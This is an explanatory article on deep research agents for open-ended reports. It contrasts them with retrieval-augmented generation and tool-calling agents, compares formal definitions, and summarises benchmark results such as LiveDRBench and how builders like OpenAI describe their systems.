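# Deep research agents for open-ended reports, and how they differ from retrieval-augmented generation and tool-calling agents

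## Three ways to connect a language model to outside information

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. What it learned about the world is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Its answers about events after training ended, such as last week's council vote, are therefore guesses, and it has no source page to cite for the figures it gives. Developers address both problems by giving the model outside text when it answers.

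That text goes into the context window, which is everything a model can take in at once: its instructions, the user's question, any documents, and what the model has written so far. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists a maximum input of 1,048,576 tokens for one current system, about the length of several long novels. A government archive or the web is far larger, so a person or a program has to choose what goes in.

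In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches a few passages from a document collection and the model answers from them, usually in one pass. A tool-calling agent carries out a request by calling functions a programmer has defined, such as "look up this order", and reading the results, often while talking with a user. A deep research agent takes an open question, plans an investigation, searches and reads over many rounds, and writes a report with citations. These designs overlap. For example, a deep research agent searches by calling tools and may keep its own notes in a small RAG system.

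### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most of the work in RAG happens before anyone asks a question. A builder takes a collection of documents, called the corpus, and cuts each one into chunks, which are passages short enough for several to fit in the context window. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) coined the name and used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The index stores these vectors, arranged so that a program can find the ones closest to a given vector without checking all 21 million.

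When a question arrives, the retriever does the fetching. It encodes the question $x$ as a vector $q(x)$ and compares that with the vector $d(z)$ of each chunk $z$. The better the two line up, the higher the chunk's score:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

The $k$ best-scoring chunks (the "top k") go forward. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with $k$ at 5 or 10. In the usual arrangement today, the software pastes all $k$ chunks into the context window beside the question and the model writes one answer. The 2020 system did something a little more elaborate. Its model considered the question with one chunk at a time, and the software added up the probabilities of each possible answer $y$, weighted by the chunk's score:

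$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

An answer that several well-ranked chunks made likely therefore beat an answer that only one weak chunk supported.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, RAG answered 44.5% exactly right, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval. The builder could also update the system by swapping the index, without retraining. Even when none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer, RAG was right 11.8% of the time, so the model was also drawing on its parameters, and the passages attached to a RAG answer are not necessarily its source.

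The pipeline always runs its steps in the same order, and no step checks whether the retrieved chunks are good enough. In *SoK*, a survey of the designs that followed, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) see this as the main weakness, because the result depends on the user's first wording, which is often vague, and the pipeline can't recover from a bad first retrieval. Some questions also can't be answered with a single retrieval, however well the user words them. If someone asks who designed the water plant in the city with the lowest leakage rate, one search has to identify the city before another can look for the designer.

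Agentic RAG lets the model control retrieval. The model decides whether to retrieve at all. If it does, it writes its own query, reads the retrieved chunks, and then either writes another query or answers. Models don't always use this freedom, though how much they use it in practice is less clear. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyzed more than 14 million search requests that agents sent to one research search service, grouped into 3.97 million sessions. In 47.77% of sessions, the agent made only one query, though one may have been enough for many of those tasks. Agents changed the number of results they requested partway through only 1.35% of sessions, although the service allowed anywhere from 1 to 100.

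Agentic RAG usually still retrieves from a prebuilt corpus. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even advanced versions rely on collections that are assembled beforehand or updated only occasionally, which leaves them weak on fast-changing or obscure topics.

### Tool-calling agents

A language model only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. It can write a refund request in a fixed format for ordinary software to process.

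The programmer first describes each function in a schema that gives its name, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it needs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a weather function that takes a location. The application sends the model the schema and the user's question, "what is the weather in Paris?" The model replies with a call containing the function's name and the argument "Paris". The application runs the function itself, gets 25 degrees, and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then answers the user or makes another call, repeating the cycle as often as the task requires. The guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, since models choose more accurately from a short list.

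*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used the same loop with thinking added, prompting a model to alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. If $A$ is the set of actions an agent can take in its environment, ReAct enlarges it to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from $A$ gets a response from the environment, while a thought from $L$ changes only the context, which later steps can build on. For question answering, the model could search for a Wikipedia page and see its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Runs were limited to seven steps for one set of questions and five for the other, because more steps did not help.

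Tool calling is well suited to customer service, which *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing how well graders judge agents, lists with code generation among the most common uses of agents. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy to follow and 15 functions, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. The agent has to find the order, calculate the savings (54.04 for the return and 41.64 for the exchange), tell her both amounts, and then call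 the return function once, for the bottle.

A program can check all this by comparing the final database with the only correct one and looking for the two numbers in the agent's messages. The agent fails the task if either check fails. This method can miss policy violations, as the τ-bench paper acknowledges. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm has broken the policy but still passes. The test is still much more reliable than any available for a long report, and it is possible only because the request has one right outcome.

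### The deep research loop

The functions a model can call may include searching and opening a page. A model that uses these two for dozens of steps and is asked to write a report at the end is roughly a deep research agent. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) describes these agents as an extension of ReAct to long searches. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides their work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and writing the answer. These stages overlap in practice, but a typical run goes as follows.

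Some agents begin by asking the user to clarify the question. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* describes a run on what publishers could gain from federated social networks, in which the agent first asked whether to take the view of an old publisher or an online-only one, and how technical to be. Agents then make a plan that breaks the question into smaller ones. In one mode of Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the user can edit this plan before the agent starts searching.

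An agent can write all its sub-questions at once and pursue them in parallel. This is fast, but no sub-question can build on the answer to another. Shi and colleagues note that parallel plans can include sub-questions that are unanswerable as written because they depend on a fact the agent hasn't found yet. An agent can also write its sub-questions one at a time, using each result to write the next, or explore several branches and drop the poor ones.

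The agent then searches, looks through the results and reads some of the pages. It also has to remember what it read, and pages fill up even a very large context window, so the software saves extracts or compresses earlier material. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, its agent uses a RAG system for this purpose, alongside a context window of a million tokens. Here RAG is one component of the agent, and its corpus is whatever the agent has gathered so far.

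The agent revises its plan as it reads. If two sources disagree about a cost, or a page mentions an option that nobody had considered, it adds a search. Deciding when to stop is harder than in customer service, where the task ends once the customer's return is complete, because another source can always add to the answer to an open question. Google describes a trade-off between completeness and both computing cost and the user's waiting time, with the model determining when it has enough information. Builders usually set a hard limit as well. The agent then drafts the report, attaches a citation to each claim that came from a source, and may revise the draft. Deep search uses the same process to find a short answer instead of writing a report. The answer, such as a name or a date, can be checked against an answer key.

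Reports differ on how long these runs are. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes hundreds of online sources and a wait of 5 to 30 minutes. The runs measured in *LongSearchEval* (2026) look smaller. It recorded 100 web-search runs from each of 16 models, and the averages for the different models ranged from 18 to 36 rounds and from 8 to 18 distinct pages opened, on 5 to 9 websites. Part of the gap is probably because *LongSearchEval* tested models in a research framework, not commercial products. Part may come from how sources are counted, because a page of search results lists many sources that the agent never opens. The scores also had little to do with how much the models searched, since no recorded search behavior correlated with them more strongly than 0.14.

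The length of the output is less in doubt. *DRBench Pro* (2026) measured average report lengths of about 4,100 words for Qwen Deep Research, 5,300 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and 9,000 for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Platformer's reporter got 4,955 words after five minutes.

### A short history

A year after RAG appeared in 2020, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, and quote a passage, which the software saved as a reference. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory was a written summary of the current state. It stopped browsing after at most 100 actions and wrote a paragraph-length answer from its saved quotes. Human judges preferred the best version's answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated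 how to use the browser. WebGPT already had much of the loop used by later deep research agents, including searching, reading, taking notes, stopping, and citing, but it did not write a plan or a long report.

ReAct followed in 2022 with the thought–action–observation pattern. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning without lookups. It did better on FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, scoring 60.9% to the other method's 56.3%. Lookups also improved grounding on HotpotQA, despite the lower score. When the researchers checked a sample of correct answers by hand, they found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of ReAct's and 14% of the other method's.

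*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the reason for ReAct's successes. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, it attributed performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to the original explanation, but less of one to the loop itself. Later systems kept the loop but trained models to use it and relied less on examples in a prompt.

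Google then announced its product, Deep Research, on December 11, 2024 (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). It drew up a plan for the user to revise or approve, searched repeatedly for a few minutes, and returned a report with links to its sources. OpenAI released a product with the same name on February 2, 2025, using a model trained by trial and error on browsing tasks. Both companies have since given users more control. Since February 2026, users of OpenAI's version have been able to interrupt a run to redirect it and restrict its searches to sites they trust.

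### One question, three systems

The following example and all its numbers are invented, but the deep research agent's counts of rounds, pages and websites stay within the measured ranges above. A coastal city of 400,000 people has had three dry years, and a council member asks whether the city should build a desalination plant.

The water utility has a RAG system over its own library of 3,000 documents, cut into 90,000 chunks. The system runs one query and retrieves eight chunks from five documents, about 2,000 words. Seconds later it returns a 250-word answer with four references. The answer fairly summarizes the utility's 2019 feasibility study, which found that a desalination plant could meet a quarter of demand at a stated cost and advised keeping the option open. The library also holds a report on leaking pipes, which argues that repairs would yield cheaper water, but the retriever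 ranked it low because it hardly mentions desalination. An agentic version might find this report by reading a line about "alternatives" and searching again for leakage. After four queries and 30 chunks, it would return 450 words that include the repairs. Neither version can report how desalination plants have fared in other cities, because no document in the library covers it.

The utility's customer-service agent has 12 functions, for things like reservoir levels, demand forecasts, tariffs and appointments. It makes five calls over three turns. It asks what size of plant the council member has in mind, then replies in 130 words with today's reservoir level, the demand forecast for 2035 and an estimate of the effect on an average bill. Unlike the figures in the RAG answer, these are current and exact. The agent can't answer whether to build the plant, because no function returns that. But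 it can register the council member's comment in the public consultation, which the other systems cannot do. Anyone can check afterwards whether the comment is in the database.

The deep research agent starts by asking three questions about the planning period, the budget, and how the council weighs cost against security in a drought. Its plan has six parts: future demand, cost, energy use, effects on marine life, alternatives, and financing. Partway through, it opens a page about a plant elsewhere that stood idle for years after the rain returned while residents kept paying for it, so it adds a seventh part on contracts. It runs 14 searches and opens 17 pages on 9 websites, in 35 rounds and 15 minutes, and writes a 5,000-word report with 60 citations. It recommends repairing pipes and reusing wastewater first. It recommends building a smaller plant only if the reservoirs fall below a certain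 level, and with a contract that lets the city pause production.

The report is the only answer that addresses the council member's question, but it is also by far the hardest to check. One of its 60 citations may point to a page that does not support the claim, the agent may have missed the best study on wastewater, and another competent analyst might read the same 17 pages and recommend building now. Checking the report properly could take a day or more, compared with a few minutes to check the RAG answer against four passages.

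The table compares the designs in their usual forms.

| | RAG | Tool-calling agent | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A collection that the builder indexed beforehand | The databases and services behind the functions | Usually the open web, plus any files the user adds |
| Number and variety of sources | Often 5 to 10 chunks, from one collection | A few records, typically from one organization | About 8 to 18 opened pages in measured runs, hundreds of sources by some builders' accounts, from a range of publishers |
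| Length of run | One retrieval and one answer, in seconds; several rounds in agentic RAG | Usually a handful of calls, spread over a conversation | Dozens of steps, over minutes |
| Who decides the next step | The programmer; in agentic RAG, the model | The model and the user in turn, within a written policy | The model, sometimes after the user has approved a plan |
| Form of output | A short answer, often with its passages | A changed record or a looked-up fact, with a brief reply | A cited report of several thousand words |
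| How success is checked | Against a known answer | By comparing the final database with the required one | No answer key; graders apply written criteria and compare claims with the cited pages |

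## What the formal definitions say

The agentic RAG system in the desalination example ran four queries over the water utility's own library. If it had run forty and written ten pages, some researchers would call it a deep research agent and others would not. They disagree partly because some define deep research as a type of system, others as a type of question, and others by what the system produces.

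### Systems and stages

Huang and colleagues describe deep research agents as systems that combine dynamic reasoning, adaptive planning and repeated tool use to gather and analyze outside information, "culminating in comprehensive outputs for accomplishing open-ended informational research tasks". They contrast these agents with RAG, which in their view makes answers more accurate but can't sustain a line of reasoning, and with older tool-using systems, which depend on predefined workflows.

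This definition is hard to apply because it sets no thresholds, though few people would object to it. An agent that rewords one query, for example, has adapted its plan a little. Huang and colleagues also apply the definition loosely. Their classification includes deep research systems with static workflows, and their table of deep research agents includes Search-R1, with question sets such as HotpotQA and Natural Questions as its tests. Answers to those questions are usually a few words long, so it is hard to see how they count as comprehensive output.

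Shi and colleagues divide deep research into three stages instead of setting a single cutoff. In agentic search, the system finds the right sources and gives a short answer. In integrated research, it combines many sources into a report and deals with conflicts between them. A "full-stack AI scientist" would also propose hypotheses and run experiments. Their scheme therefore counts an agent that only finds short answers as an early stage of deep research.

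They compare these stages with standard RAG on eleven features. Agentic search differs from standard RAG on seven of them. For example, it can use various tools, has working memory, can correct a bad step, and follows a flexible workflow instead of a fixed one. (One of the seven is doubtful, since they credit standard RAG with long-form answers but list its output as short.) Integrated research differs from agentic search on only two features, both of which concern the output. On this account, an agent that looks up short answers already has most of the features of a deep research agent.

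### Same tools, different output

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, draw the line between deep search and deep research in the same place and write it out formally. They give both agents the same three actions:

$$A_{\text{search}} = A_{\text{research}} = \{\text{web search},\ \text{web fetch},\ \text{stop}\}$$

A search returns the titles, addresses and snippets of the top results, and a fetch returns the content of one page. The deep search agent stops when it has an answer and some evidence for it. The deep research agent builds up a pool of documents $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ and then writes a report $r$ from the question $q$ and the pool:

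$$r = f_\theta(q, D)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the language model, with parameters $\theta$. Yu and colleagues judge the report on three criteria. Grounding, $G(r, D)$, is whether the documents support the report's claims. Consistency, $C(r, D)$, is whether the report reconciles sources that disagree. Completeness, $U(r, q)$, is whether the report does what the user asked. A good report needs all three, so an agent can't compensate for invented facts by making the report more complete.

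None of these measures compares the pool with everything the agent could have found. If the best study on reusing wastewater were missing from $D$, the report could still be well grounded, consistent and apparently complete.

The equation also fits ordinary RAG, with the top $k$ chunks as $D$, because it doesn't specify how to obtain $D$. So it distinguishes deep research from deep search, but not from RAG.

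Deep search is not a smaller job than deep research, either. When Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B on four deep search benchmarks, it averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in another survey called *Deep Research*, also distinguish deep research by what the agent does with the evidence. They consider deep search good at acquiring information but insufficient for tasks that require synthesis, where the agent must combine its findings into a structured analysis.

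### A type of question

In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) define deep research by the high "fan-out" of its search, not by a long report. One question leads to many concepts that the researcher has to explore, and working through them takes thought. The paper treats writing up the findings as a text-generation problem that other researchers can study separately.

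Their definition applies to a question together with a corpus. It asks what an ideal human expert, who doesn't already know the answer, would have to do. The question is a deep research question if it has both of these properties:

- Search intensity: the expert has to process a large number of information units. A unit is roughly a paragraph, or one chunk in a retrieval system. A typical threshold is 20 units, found through at least 10 search queries.
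- Reasoning intensity: finding the units, processing them or combining them takes non-trivial reasoning. The proposed test is whether the expert would need more than ten minutes with tools such as web search.

Only one of the three parts of the work has to be hard. If someone asks for a material with certain measured properties, the hard part is working out what to search for. If they ask for a list of films that meet several criteria, finding a catalog is easy, but each film needs checking. If they ask for a survey of open-weight language models from American companies, most of the effort goes into comparing the search results.

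A question can fall short of the definition by needing too little searching or too little thought. "Properties of the material used in this paper" needs hardly any searching, and a list of the papers accepted at a conference needs hardly any thought. The researchers judge that HotpotQA questions need little of either.

Java and colleagues represent the work as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows in which no path leads back to its start. The points are pieces of information, beginning with the user's question, and the arrows are actions such as searching or reasoning. In the desalination example, a search about other cities' plants is an arrow from the council member's question to the page on the idle plant. More arrows lead from that page, and from another on how cities pay for water, to the claim that the contract should let the city pause production. A question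 with high fan-out has many arrows leaving its early points. The graph is meant to show what an expert would need to do, so a question does not count as harder because an agent took unnecessary steps.

Java and colleagues propose the ten-minute threshold without deriving it from any measurement, and they acknowledge that both kinds of intensity are difficult to quantify. A question might also pass the reasoning test only because answering it takes a long time. For example, checking the running times of 100 films could take well over ten minutes but require almost no reasoning.

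A larger objection to leaving out the report is that its claims may depend on one another. Java and colleagues represent the answer as a list of claims and assume that the top-level claims are independent. That works for a list of films. But in the desalination report, the recommendation to repair pipes first depends on the cost of repairs, the likely demand and how much the council fears a drought, and most of the value is in how the report weighs these. Some errors also arise only in the writing. For example, Yu and colleagues found reports with claims that the retrieved evidence did not support. One could respond by counting comparisons and recommendations as claims too, with their reasons as subclaims, but someone would then have to write down the correct recommendation beforehand, and an open question may not have one.

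### Scoring claims inside claims

What Java and colleagues get in return is a way of scoring answers. Precision is the share of an agent's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct claims that it found. They adapt both to answers in which each claim has subclaims, such as a date or the document that supports it. If $A$ is the agent's list of claims and $A^*$ is the answer key,

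$$\text{Prec}(A) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(A_i)\, \text{Prec}(A_i)}{|A|} \qquad \text{Rec}(A) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(A_i)\, \text{Rec}(A_i)}{|A^*|}$$

Here $s(A_i)$ is usually 1 if claim $i$ agrees with the key and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is an optional weight. $\text{Prec}(A_i)$ and $\text{Rec}(A_i)$ are the same measures applied to the claim's subclaims, and both equal 1 if it has none.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone asks which cities built a desalination plant and shut it within five years. The answer key has five cities, each with two subclaims: the year of closure and a source. The agent names four cities. City A and both its subclaims are correct, so it contributes 1. City B is correct but has the wrong source, so it contributes 0.5. City C is correct, but its year and source are both wrong, so it contributes 0. City D is not in the key, so it contributes 0 regardless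 of its subclaims.

The total is 1.5. Precision is 1.5 divided by the four cities named, or 0.375, and recall is 1.5 divided by the five in the key, or 0.30. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.33. If the names alone counted, precision would be 0.75, recall 0.60 and F1 0.67, so requiring the agent to back up its answers halves its score.

Java and colleagues give City C zero, even though the agent got it right, so that a model can't score well by remembering answers from training without doing the research. They also offer a strict version, which takes the lowest contribution instead of the average. The agent above gets 0 on that version, and only a complete list with no errors gets 1. The strict version would suit a user who would stop trusting a claim after finding one false subclaim beneath it.

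### LiveDRBench

Java and colleagues built a benchmark, LiveDRBench, to test systems on questions of this type. It has 100 tasks in eight categories, many of them made by inverting existing tasks. In an existing task, a model might read a scientific paper and report the properties of the material in it. In the inverted task, the model gets the properties and has to find the material and the paper. One prompt lists a band gap of 3.35 electronvolts, a binding energy, two lattice constants and one further measurement, and the system has to search the whole web for a match. Inversion turns a reading task into a search task with an answer that the researchers can still check.

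They tested three commercial systems in 2025, typing the tasks into the chat interfaces by hand. When a system asked a clarifying question, they told it to go ahead. The table gives F1 scores, rounded to two decimals.

| Category | Tasks | What the system has to find | OpenAI | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFacts Materials | 17 | A material with given properties, and its paper | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
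| SciFacts Geo | 19 | Papers that use all the listed geographic datasets | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| NovelDS Identification | 6 | A dataset with unusual features | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| NovelDS Identification and Extraction | 11 | A dataset, plus specific findings from its paper | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| NovelDS Peer Retrieval | 3 | Comparable datasets on one problem | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| PriorArt | 17 | Earlier papers containing the ideas in a made-up abstract | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
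| Entities | 20 | Every film, book, athlete or similar item that meets set criteria | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Flights | 7 | A flight incident from its description, with its causes or timeline | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| All, weighted by number of tasks | 100 | | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The nested scoring explains some of the low numbers. On SciFacts Materials, OpenAI's system scored 0.74 for naming the paper and 0.50 for naming the material, but only 0.31 for getting both. A typical Entities task requires checking 80 to 140 items to find the 8 to 30 that qualify. On these tasks the system's precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.53, so most of the items it listed were correct, but it missed nearly half of those that qualified. Java and colleagues remark that the procedure for these tasks is straightforward, if laborious. This fits a little awkwardly with a definition that requires non-trivial reasoning,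 because Entities is the largest category.

They also tested six models that could search the web but weren't sold as deep research systems. All six scored zero on SciFacts Materials. But OpenAI's o4-mini, thinking for about 30 seconds, beat Gemini's deep research system in four of the eight categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search beat the deep research system built on the same model in two categories, including PriorArt, where it scored 0.31 and the deep research system scored 0.08. Deep research products therefore did not reliably do better on deep research questions in 2025, although OpenAI's came first in every category.

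The scores depend on GPT-4o, which judged whether each claim matched the key. Java and colleagues repeated the scoring by hand and got almost the same averages, 0.556 against 0.555 for OpenAI's system, so the judge doesn't seem to be a problem. The key is more of a concern, because it includes only answers that the researchers or the tested systems found. Java and colleagues checked every system's answers by hand and added any correct ones that the key lacked, but a newer system could still lose points for a correct answer missing from the key. Recall is therefore measured only against the answers found so far.

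### Sources, branches and backtracking

Java and colleagues then examined how the systems searched on 19 of the 20 NovelDS tasks. They counted the websites each system visited. They also had GPT-4o count each system's branches (distinct lines of inquiry or subgoals) and backtracking (revisiting or abandoning an earlier idea) in the reasoning summaries that the products display.

Perplexity's system visited more than 40 websites per task on average and scored 0.41 on these tasks. OpenAI's visited more than 20, scored 0.55, and branched and backtracked the most. Gemini's had the best score per website but the lowest score overall, 0.35. Java and colleagues suspect that it stopped too early. All three systems branched more often than they backtracked.

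They think OpenAI's branching and backtracking probably contributed to its higher score. This is possible, but three systems are too few to tell, because OpenAI's product also differed from the others in its model and training. *LongSearchEval*, which tested 16 models, found almost no relation between search behavior and scores. The Perplexity result is more useful because it shows that reading more websites is not enough on its own.

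Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) added a measure of coverage when they presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Each task has a minimal set of searches needed to find and extract the answer, and they counted how many of these each system made. OpenAI's system covered 66.0%, Perplexity's 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%. DeepResearcher, an open-source agent new to the comparison, covered 53.4%.

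They conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck. OpenAI's system issued the most independent queries, 64 on average, plus 34 that built on earlier results. But DeepResearcher reached 53.4% coverage with about 5 of each, while Perplexity's and Gemini's systems covered less with 40 and 63 queries in total. Choosing the right searches seems to matter at least as much as making many. DeepResearcher still scored far below OpenAI's system overall, so choosing the right searches is not enough for a high score.

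No score for a newer system on the full benchmark appears to be public. The 2026 abstract of *Characterizing Deep Research* still gives 0.55 as the best result, and the page for Microsoft's *LiveDRBench* has no leaderboard and only the first version of the tasks, collected in May and June 2025. Developers tend to test newer systems on report writing instead. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares its system with deep research products running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on three other benchmarks. The 0.55 is therefore a 2025 product's score and probably a poor guide to what current systems can do.

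Microsoft also cautions that the LiveDRBench dataset is less representative of questions that require judging the prose of long reports. By Yu and colleagues' definition, much of the dataset is deep search rather than deep research.

### Four awkward cases

The table below applies the definitions to borderline cases. The papers discuss only some of them directly, so most verdicts are inferences from the wording of each definition.

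| Case | Huang and colleagues | Java and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of films, after a web page has published it | Depends on the system, not the page | No | Deep search | First stage at most |
| A one-line answer after 200 searches | No | Yes, if an expert would also need many | Deep search | First stage |
| A long report on one document that the user supplies | No | No | Barely | No |
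| A long report by agentic RAG over a company archive | Probably | Yes, if the question is hard enough | Yes, apart from the web tools | Second stage |

In the film example from Java and colleagues, listing all the Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women stops being a research task if a page already gives the list. Their example of a question that still qualifies adds a running time of 80 to 95 minutes, which makes it much less likely that anyone has published the answer. This is sensible if the aim is to measure difficulty, but it means that the same question can be deep research one day and simple lookup the next, even for the same agent. It also means that a benchmark on the open web gets easier as people publish new pages, and that users often can't know beforehand which type of question they are asking.

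The definitions disagree on whether finding a one-line answer counts as deep research. Java and colleagues give GAIA, a set of hard questions with single short answers, as an example of deep research, while Yu and colleagues use it to test deep search. Nobody disputes how such agents work or how many steps they need, so the disagreement is mostly about naming, but it affects how to interpret a score. A high score on GAIA shows that an agent can find obscure facts, but is little evidence that it can reconcile six cost estimates in a report.

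By Java and colleagues' definition, a question that an expert would have answered in three searches isn't deep research, even if an agent needed 200 because its queries were bad.

A long report on a single document shows why length can't be the test for deep research. A 200-page financial report contains far more than 20 information units, and analyzing it might take an expert all day, but if the user attaches the file, there is almost nothing to search for. Java and colleagues put this work in a separate group, high in reasoning and low in search. Yu and colleagues' equation still applies when the pool contains one document, but there are no other sources for it to be consistent with.

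Researchers disagree more about the company archive than about the other cases. Huang and colleagues treat dependence on a prebuilt corpus as a limit of agentic RAG that deep research agents overcome. But their definition requires only external information, and their diagram of a deep research agent includes searches of offline databases. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) defines deep research as producing cited reports by searching "hundreds of live websites". This definition excludes searches of any archive, as well as the much smaller web-search runs that *LongSearchEval* recorded. Shi and colleagues accept local files as sources, and *DRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for what it calls enterprise deep research.

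The broader view is easier to defend. An analyst who spends a week reading a company's files and writes a report on why a product failed has done research, even though the files weren't on the web.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Java and colleagues call deep research an "extreme" version of multi-hop RAG, which combines information from more than one document. Typical multi-hop questions involve 3 to 5 information units, while their threshold for deep research is 20. On this view, the two differ only in degree. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also places deep research agents on a spectrum, from light factual lookup to long independent synthesis, and reports that most of them converge on the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and writing.

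A deep research agent has all four properties that Mishra and colleagues require of an agentic RAG system, including a working memory that lasts from one step to the next. The remaining differences are mostly in quantity, including the number of searches, the variety of sources, the minutes spent and the pages written. Nobody has shown that the thresholds of 20 units or ten minutes mark a difference in kind.

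One-pass RAG differs in kind from both types of agent because, unlike them, it cannot use what it reads to change what it searches for next. Even a one-pass system that retrieves 500 chunks selects all of them before reading any, so raising $k$ cannot substitute for a follow-up query.

The lack of an answer key is also a difference in kind, but it comes more from the question than from the system's design. A recommendation on whether to build a desalination plant has no answer key even when a one-pass RAG system writes it. Mishra and colleagues describe the goal of agentic RAG as getting close to an ideal response, $y^*$, with the least computation. An open-ended question may have many good responses that disagree, so whoever trains or grades the agent first has to decide what to use in place of $y^*$.

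So the utility could turn its agentic RAG system into a deep research agent without redesigning it. It would have to let the system run longer, ask it an open question and accept a report as the answer. Adding web access would make the report on desalination much better, but under most of these definitions it wouldn't change how the system is classified.

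## How builders describe their systems

Deep research agents differ from agentic RAG systems in more than how long they run. OpenAI trained a model specifically to browse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided each investigation among several agents working in parallel. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops the LongCat models, has a group of agents write a detailed specification of the report before other agents research its sections.

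Each company had to decide how its system plans, where it stores what it has read once the context window is full, when it stops, and how it writes the report. The builders' documents are the best source on these decisions because outsiders can't see most of the software. They are weaker evidence of how well the decisions work, because the builders chose the tests and often didn't publish the tasks.

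### OpenAI: one trained model

OpenAI's deep research launched in February 2025 on a version of o3 adapted for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in successful attempts. The tasks came from a range of fields and required a web browser and Python, the programming language the model uses for calculations and charts. OpenAI credits this training with the model's ability to plan a long run, backtrack, and change course when it finds something unexpected, so the model learned to plan rather than having a programmer add planning as a separate step.

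OpenAI published several recorded runs, with short summaries of the model's reasoning between actions. In one, a chemist asks how well a standard model predicts the way mixtures of gases dissolve in glassy polymers. The agent searches, selects a paper that is probably open access, and reads through it. Two of the equations seem to be images, and the summaries mention looking for the PDF or an earlier source. They also mention that a phrase is possibly related to superconducting cables. After more than 20 searches and page visits, the agent proposes a set of sections, runs one last search, and selects four sources to rely on. OpenAI estimates the time saved at four hours.

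OpenAI does not explain what happens when the pages no longer fit in the context window. The sources in the chemistry run are numbered up to at least 22, so the software keeps some kind of list, but that list could hold full pages, extracts or only links. OpenAI also gives no rule for when the agent stops, saying only that it takes the time it needs.

Stopping later seems to help. OpenAI capped the number of tool calls at different levels, up to about 80, and reports that the agent did better on expert-level tasks the more it browsed. Experts also judged that the agent had automated several hours of difficult work. But the scales on OpenAI's pass-rate charts end at 20% and 25%, so the agent must have failed most of these tasks. OpenAI published a few examples, but not the full set of tasks or the criteria for a pass.

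The launch post also gives scores on two public tests with short answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 3,000 expert-level questions, the deep research model scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI lists only the deep research model as using browsing and Python, so the gap combines the effects of the tools, the training and a newer model. On GAIA, the deep research model scored 67.4% with one attempt per question, compared with a previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI had found that GAIA's answers were widely leaked online, so it blocked several sites to keep the agent from reading them.

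OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes invents facts or draws wrong conclusions, though less often than other ChatGPT models in internal tests. The agent could also fail to tell authoritative information from rumor, and it often did not convey how uncertain it was. These last two problems matter more in a report than in a short answer, because a reader can look up a single date but depends on the agent to flag which claims in a 5,000-word report rest on weak sources.

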